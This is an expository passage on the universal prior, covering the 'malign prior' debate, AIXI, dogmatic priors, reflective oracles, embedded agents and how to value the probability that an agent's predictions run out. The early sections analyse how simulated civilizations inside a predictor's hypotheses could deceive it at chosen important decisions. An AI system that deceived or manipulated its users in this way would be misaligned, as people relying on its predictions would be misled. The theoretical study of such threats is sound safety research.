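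### Would they want to, and could they compute enough?

Cohen also doubts that the inhabitants would have a motive to alter their universe's output. If they believe they exist only because somebody finds that output accurate, they have strong reason not to alter it, since one false bit might end their world. Christiano replied that he does not imagine anyone running these programs. Someone who reasons about the prior would only think about what the inhabitants do. That removes the danger to the inhabitants but makes their motive stranger, because they would have to act on the chance that a being who never observes them correctly infers how they act. Christiano conceded that the argument fails if no civilization reasons like this, and he expected many people to disagree with him mainly on this point.

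A weak motive might be enough. Suppose the inhabitants' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary program, or 99.9 per cent of the total. If the inhabitants make the attempt in only half of all cases, the ratio falls to 500 and their share is still 99.8 per cent. If they make it in one case in a hundred, their weight falls by a factor of 100, which is equivalent to making their programs less than 7 bits longer.

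Civilizations with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Xu also suggests that a hundred equal rivals could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, though this would require them to cooperate without communicating. Wyeth lists coordination among his obstacles, and suspects that caring about influence over all mathematical universes is a philosophical mistake.

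The inhabitants also have to simulate our universe closely enough to reproduce our data. The prior doesn't penalize long running times, but the inhabitants have other uses for their computers. Xu expects the amount of computation to be roughly fixed, so that they could use the same calculation for many targets. He admits that the amount grows if a target's decisions depend on the exact details of its history.

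The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that the argument had never made sense to him. One difficulty is that the prior is incomputable, while all the universes in it are computable. Their inhabitants can't calculate what someone using the exact prior would predict, and nobody in a computable universe could use it. If the predictor uses an approximation with a time limit, the limit may exclude any program that first has to evolve life and then simulate another universe. The argument then applies only to predictors who estimate the prior by reasoning about programs they can't run. Christiano had that kind of predictor in mind, but in the discussion of Xu's summary he agreed that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

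### Does a harmless program get the same saving?

The inhabitants gain weight by restricting themselves to data that matter to somebody. Cohen objects that a program could do this directly, by searching all universes for data that someone uses in an important decision and printing those data with their usual relative weights. This program would get the same gain $g$ without inhabitants who might later lie. It would still outweigh the ordinary program, but the predictions would stay accurate. Cohen estimates the bits needed for each step, leaving out the basic bits that both programs need.

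| What the program must supply | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Reasoning beings arise | 18 |
| The output has not started before they can control it | 18 |
| They guess correctly how the output works | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| They decide to deceive at some point | 5 |
| Total for the malign program | 96 |
| A direct search for important data | 30 |

These figures give the harmless program $2^{66}$ times the weight of the malign one. Cohen called the figures rough, and during the discussion he reduced the 40 bits to 25.

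Christiano objected to the first three rows. If one program can search all universes for important decisions, another can search them for a signal that a civilization built to be found. He thought it extremely likely that the second search has the shorter description, because the civilization can choose whatever signal is easiest to describe. The 15 and 5 bits together also imply that only one civilization in a million would try, which he found surprising.

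Cohen's first impression was that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Suppose the direct search takes 30 bits and the search for signals takes 20. If the civilization's decisions take another 20, the malign program needs 40 bits and gets about 1,000 times less weight than the direct search. If one civilization in 32 tries, the decisions take only 5 bits, so the malign program needs 25 and gets 32 times more weight. Nobody has written any of these programs, and a change of reference machine could easily shift either length by more than 15 bits. Cohen's objection removes the apparent margin of a hundred bits or more, because the saving on the address no longer favours the malign program, but with lengths this uncertain it doesn't refute the argument.

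Wyeth quotes a comment by Wei Dai that gives another argument for the malign side. Suppose a civilization with the same laws of physics as ours builds a trillion physical copies of our planet, with hidden devices for interfering at crucial moments. Dai thinks a pointer to each copy is about as long as the pointer to the original, so the copies together have far more weight. As with the observers in UDASSA, this holds if the pointer consists of coordinates, but not if the program numbers the copies.

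Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's summary, attributes the problem to *bridge rules*, the part of a hypothesis that connects the physics of a world to the predictor's observations. These rules serve the same purpose as Hutter's observer program. Malign hypotheses get more weight because they need fewer bits to specify the rules, and she expects the same problem in any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. David Matolcsi likewise argues, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

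Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, dispenses with bridge rules. She claims only that this removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, not that it eliminates them. Christiano agreed that it removes one advantage, but thought they would still gain by concentrating on important decisions. Xu's suggestion of choosing the reference machine by some unpredictable historical detail would instead remove the 20 to 30 bits that the inhabitants gain by favouring certain machines, but not the bits they save on the address.

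### How long the influence could last

The bound on total error still applies. John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's summary, concludes from this bound that the problem must disappear with enough data, though nobody can calculate how much is enough. In the example above, the malign programs had $2^{121}$ times the weight of the ordinary one. By the same reasoning as for the 20-bit program earlier, the prior can give the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 121 times. In a million predictions, 121 errors is a tiny rate, but the inhabitants choose which predictions to falsify, so 121 might be enough for their purposes.

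Wentworth notes that the guarantee fails if the data depend on the prior's own predictions, since the source of the data is then no longer computable. Christiano adds that some predictions are never tested against data. If we ask what would happen under each of two plans and carry out only the first, the inhabitants can lie about the second without their hypothesis losing any weight.

A program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because the lie follows from what the program's inhabitants want and is not written into the program. Wyeth makes a better objection to such programs, which is that a complete hypothesis still has to determine when the inhabitants interfere. Few moments have short descriptions, so the danger at a typical moment declines, for the same reason that the probability of a 0 after $n$ ones is about $2^{-K(n)}$.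 Dai had argued that the weight of the simulations need not fall, because a civilization can stop each one soon after interfering and start a fresh copy of our undisturbed history. Wyeth still thinks we would eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere.

The decline is very slow, however. With the earlier method for describing whole numbers, an ordinary moment near the millionth takes about 29 bits to specify, and one near the trillionth takes about 51. A malign program with a 121-bit advantage would still be 70 bits ahead at the trillionth moment.

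## The prior inside a theory of rational agents

Most observers act as well as predict, and their actions affect what they see next. Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory of prediction to this case in 2000 with *AIXI*, an ideal agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior over environments. The name combines AI with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the universal mixture.

### How AIXI chooses

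AIXI and its environment take turns. At time $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. An environment is a program $p$ that reads the actions and prints the percepts. If the agent lives for $m$ steps, its action at time $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

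The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that print the percepts $e_1 \dots e_m$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, so it is the universal prior with the actions as a second input. Programs that would have printed a different past contribute nothing, which is how the formula applies Bayes' rule. The bracket contains the future rewards. Each remaining sum runs over the percepts that might arrive at that step, and each max picks the best action given everything seen by then. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees $e_t$ before choosing $a_{t+1}$.

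Suppose AIXI has two buttons and one press remaining, and only two programs fit its past. The left button gives half a point in both programs. The right button gives nothing in program A, which is 20 bits long, and a full point in program B, which is 23 bits long. A is three bits shorter, so it has eight times the weight, and the probability of B is 1/9. The expected reward is 1/2 for the left button and 1/9 for the right, so AIXI presses the left button.

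With $n$ presses left, it could try the right button once and then stay with whichever button is better. That plan is worth

$$\tfrac19\,n + \tfrac89\cdot\tfrac12\,(n-1) = \frac{5n-4}{9},$$

while pressing left every time is worth $n/2$. The two are equal at $n = 8$, and with more presses than that AIXI tries the right button. If B took 30 bits instead of 23, the odds against it would be 1,024 to 1, and AIXI would try the right button only with more than 1,024 presses left.

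Ordinary decision theory tells the agent in this example to maximize expected utility, but it doesn't supply the 1/9. Someone who gave B eight times the weight of A would press right at once, and would be just as rational by the standard of expected utility. AIXI's prior assigns a probability to every computable environment before the agent has any experience, but this makes the agent's behaviour depend on program lengths and therefore on the reference machine. AIXI also gets its goals from outside, since it takes the rewards as given.

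### A prior that experience never corrects

Now add program C, which takes only 10 bits. In C the left button again gives half a point, but after the first press of the right button neither button ever gives points again. The weights of C, A and B are in the ratio 8,192 to 8 to 1. Trying the right button is now worth less than $n/1{,}600$, against $n/2$ for staying with the left one, so the experiment isn't worthwhile however long the agent lives. Pressing left doesn't help the agent tell the programs apart, because all three predict the same half point and their odds never change. If B is the true environment, the agent will never discover that it could have got twice as many points.

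Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turn this kind of trap into a theorem. They let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and discount later ones, so the value of a policy is a weighted average reward, also between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Let ν be an environment that returns percepts just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first departure. Then form the new mixture

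$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, since every environment keeps a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call the prior behind it *dogmatic*, because the agent follows π for fear of "going to hell".

With ε = 0.01, ν has 100/101 of the total weight and ξ has 1/101. While the agent follows π, both give every percept the same probability, so these weights don't change. Leaving π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the weighted mixture is at most 1/101. Following π has the same expected value under the mixture as under ξ. AIXI therefore follows π at every step where that value is above 0.01, and leaves it only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

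For example, the agent might earn one point for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI with the dogmatic prior will follow π and average 1/3 of a point per bit, although tossing a coin would average 1/2. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this, because later punishments don't affect its choices.

The invariance theorem gives no protection, because the dogmatic machine can be close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. The interpreter for the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, which are all short if π is something like "always press left". A predictor using the dogmatic machine would lose only about 7 bits more in total than one using the ordinary machine, but an agent using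 it could lose nearly all the reward it might ever have earned.

The difference comes from what each one observes. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecast, so every confident mistake reduces the weight of the programs that caused it. An agent sees only the results of the action it took. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but this isn't guaranteed for policies it never tries. In the example with program C, every forecast the agent can check is perfect.

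A finite lifetime allows even stranger priors. Suppose an agent lives for 100 steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. We can build a machine on which every program starts with 100 arbitrary bits, one for each step, that determine whether the agent's action is swapped before it reaches the environment. Averaged over all possible strings of 100 bits, the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easy to dismiss as unnatural because its shortest program is more than 100 bits long, but a dogmatic machine for a simple policy has no such obvious defect.

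Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other, but they admit that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid any choice by letting machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. None of this shows that AIXI would be dogmatic on an ordinary programming language. But a proof that it would not be has to use some property of that language besides universality, and nobody has identified that property.

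### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that this means no other agent can earn more reward in one environment without earning less in another. It adds that you still would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system that starts with knowledge of our roads would drive far better.

According to Leike and Hutter, Pareto optimality is even weaker than this suggests, because every policy has it, including that of an agent that never does anything. Suppose policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two must then act differently after some history. We can write a program that reproduces that history and afterwards gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π beats σ, contradicting the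 assumption. The program stores only one finite history and one action, so it exists even if π is uncomputable.

Prediction has a similar theorem. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the universal prior is Pareto optimal as a predictor, and notes that a predictor tailored to one source can easily beat it on that source, though it will probably do worse on others. Pareto optimality isn't very demanding for predictors either. Any computable predictor that gives every string a positive probability is the best possible predictor for data drawn from its own probabilities, so no other predictor can beat it on every source. But the case for $M$ as a predictor doesn't depend on Pareto optimality, since $M$ also has bounds on its total error.

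AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, provided that the agent and the test use the same machine. The measure is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. If the agent and the test use different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test's machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence, though they still think it may serve as a gold standard.

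Bad priors do less damage when mistakes are reversible. In an *ergodic Markov decision process*, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. An agent whose prior covers only such environments, and who looks further and further ahead as time passes, approaches the best possible performance. A dogmatic prior can't work there because no environment in the class contains a permanent hell.

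For the full class, one remedy is an agent that explores more than its prior recommends, such as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp. On average over time, its value approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where no action makes any difference counts as optimal. It is therefore unclear whether this is the right kind of optimality, and Leike and Hutter leave open what would be better.

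### An agent inside its own environment

AIXI's environment programs, like Hutter's pair $(q, s)$, must generate a world and extract one agent's percepts from it. They must also specify where the agent's actions enter the world, which is unnecessary for a mere observer. For a person, this might mean specifying which nerves to set at each step. But the brain is part of the physical world, so the laws of physics in $q$ already determine what those nerves do. An environment program for AIXI has to override the laws at that point, as if the agent were outside the world and operated a body by remote control.

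Because of this separation, AIXI cannot represent some environments. Its mixture contains the lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below. AIXI's own choices are not lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI, such as an opponent in a game, is not in the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the convergence theorem then no longer applies. Without a guarantee, AIXI might still predict its opponent well, just as $M$ can do well in some uncomputable worlds.

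The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer met this difficulty in 1993 when they studied players who learn about each other by Bayes' rule. A player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to how the other players actually behave. If every player's prior contains one, the players of a repeated game eventually predict each other correctly and play close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

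The condition is hard to meet for a large class of strategies. Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies the other might use, and chooses the best reply given their beliefs about which one it will be. The first player's best reply may be missing from the second player's list. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, and so does their best reply, which may be missing from the first player's list. Adding that one changes the first player's reply again. A solution needs a class of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies in it.

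In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found such a class using a *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm could. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine $T$ print a 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle.

The oracle can answer a machine's questions about itself without contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$, the threshold in the question. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine never prints a 1, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the machine always prints a 1, which also makes the answer wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine prints a 1 with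 probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that is consistent in this way for all machines at once.

A version of AIXI whose mixture covers every machine with access to the reflective oracle is itself such a machine, so each of these agents can represent the others. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. No reflective oracle is computable, because a computable one would allow a computable predictor to learn every computable pattern, which Putnam's argument rules out.

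These agents still treat themselves as separate from their environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by replacing environments with *universes*, programs that print the agent's actions and percepts in turn on a single tape. The agent then predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. In Hutter's terms, the observer program now reads off both actions and observations, and the universe needs no outside input.

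Giving such an agent the ordinary universal mixture does not work, because the agent's behaviour again falls outside the class. Meulemans and colleagues cite another paper by Wyeth and Hutter in which an agent of this type fails to learn from certain uncomputable sequences of actions and percepts. They therefore extend the reflective-oracle construction to universes and also offer an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about a universal mixture, such as whether the mixture gives a 1 a probability above $p$ after a given history. The mixture covers machines that consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent mixture exists for each suitable prior, but don't know whether it is unique.

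Reflective oracles let agents have different priors and plan over an infinite future. But when a machine never produces an answer, the oracle may arbitrarily assign the machine's missing probability to 0 or 1, so the predictions partly depend on something unrelated to simplicity. The reflective universal inductor leaves the missing probability out, but all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

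An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of one agent play a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If we hold the other player's choice fixed, defecting gains at least one point. But suppose the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9. It then expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points given that it cooperates, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 given that it defects. An agent that conditions on its own action therefore cooperates.

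The preference for short programs encourages an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what other agents will do. If one agent's program takes 10,000 bits, a program for a universe with two copies of that agent needs those bits only once, plus a short instruction to run the agent twice. A program for a universe with two unrelated agents of that size needs about 20,000 bits. The universal prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble oneself. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should count its own choice as evidence about others. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the practice partly because it permits cooperation, so the cooperation is not an independent argument for it.

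A grain of truth doesn't solve the problem with untried actions either, because it guarantees correct predictions only along the history that actually occurs. The agents settle into what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may be wrong. Those beliefs are also odd for an agent that predicts itself. If it is nearly certain that it won't press the right button, its forecast of what would happen if it did depends on the few universes in which it does.

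### Death or ignorance

The probability that reflective oracles distribute arbitrarily is the same missing probability that makes $M$ a semimeasure. It is mostly a technical matter for a forecaster of an endless sequence, but an agent has to attach a value to it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two ways of doing so.

The usual reading is that the percepts stop because the agent has died. It keeps the rewards it has already collected and gets nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 pays 1 point. Action 2 pays 2 points, but half the time the environment stops before paying and never returns another percept. The first reward counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth

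$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

so the agent plays safe.

Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as *ignorance*. On this view, a program that stops printing has stopped making predictions, but the agent's life goes on in some way the program does not describe. The semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, which is called a *Choquet integral*.

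If 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same result as death. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, and action 2 becomes the better choice. A third option is to rescale the probabilities, as Solomonoff did, which removes the danger.

| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
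|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, with 0 a possible reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, with only 1 and 2 possible | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the list of possible rewards includes 0, a reward this environment never gives. It seems wrong that this detail should determine whether the agent takes the risk.

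The death reading gives an odd result if we subtract 3 from every reward. The actions now give rewards of −2 and −1, and their ranking should arguably stay the same. But death still counts as 0, which is now better than either reward. Action 1 is worth −2 and action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the dangerous action. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues on the suicidal behaviour of agents with negative rewards. Under the pessimistic reading, subtracting 3 lowers both values by 3, and the choice doesn't change.

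Wyeth and Hutter want agents that can pursue goals other than a sum of rewards, which makes the question harder to avoid. Their version of AIXI can assign a utility to any history, including one that ends. The utility function must be continuous, meaning roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but if it never presses the button, it gets nothing.

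The pessimistic reading also has a technical advantage. If the utility function and the probabilities are lower semicomputable, so is the best achievable value. Under the death reading this can fail when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter leave the question open. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

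Hutter's division into two programs gives another reason to doubt the death reading. When a camera breaks in the universe that $q$ generates, the observer program $s$ might stop, or it might print 0s forever. The camera is broken either way, but only stopping adds to the missing probability. A flaw in its code could also make $s$ stop while the camera still works. The missing probability therefore depends on whether programs stop printing, which need not match what happens to the agent.

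### Valuing states instead of actions

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in putting the agent into the world. Their framework of 2012, *space-time embedded intelligence*, drops AIXI's assumptions that an agent has perfect memory and huge computing resources and cannot modify itself. Leuenberger presents their formula for the expected total utility of an agent as

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

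Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's entire policy at time $t$, and ρ is the probability that the agent will have become $\pi_t$, given what it was before. The utility function is $u$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no max over actions. The world computes each new version of the agent, and the formula gives the value of starting from a given version.

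Leuenberger combines this framework with observer localization. For a human, $\pi_t$ would be a brain state detailed enough to determine the person's strategy. The mind-states that his version of the observer program extracts are also brain states, so he treats policy and experience as the same string and replaces ρ with the universal prior over sequences of mind-states.

To calculate a value, he conditions on the agent's present mind-state $a$. All his agent knows is that $a$ occurs somewhere in the output of a random program. The expected total utility then becomes a sum over all mind-states $b$,

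$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b \mid a)\,u(b),$$

where $u(b)$ is the pleasure minus the suffering in $b$. By his derivation, the weight $w(b \mid a)$ is proportional to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$ up to a bounded factor, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $b$ when given $a$.

Suppose that, given your present state, your state tomorrow takes 300 bits to specify and a stranger's takes 310. Your own state then has about 1,000 times the weight of the stranger's, but the stranger's still counts. Mind-states that are more similar in this algorithmic sense give each other more weight. When two states belong to the same universe, the present state already carries most of the information about that universe's laws, so the difference in weight comes mainly from the observer programs, which are the instructions for finding each state. In this theory, the length of an observer program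 therefore helps to determine how much one person should care about another.

The derivation doesn't establish much about ethics. The weights come partly from Leuenberger's choice of γ, which favours mind-states at positions with short descriptions. These positions don't have to follow the order of time, so yesterday's pain can weigh as much as tomorrow's. Switching to a reference machine that made one description ten bits longer would also cut a weight by a factor of about 1,000, which is as large as the difference between the weights for you and the stranger.

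It is also unclear how to use the formula to make a decision. Leuenberger assumes a deterministic universe, so the program already fixes every later mind-state, and he leaves readers to reconcile this with free will as they do in ordinary life. One could compare $V(a)$ for the mind-state of someone who has just decided to act with its value for someone who has just decided not to. This would treat the decision as evidence about which sequence of mind-states one belongs to, just as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own actions as evidence about the universe.
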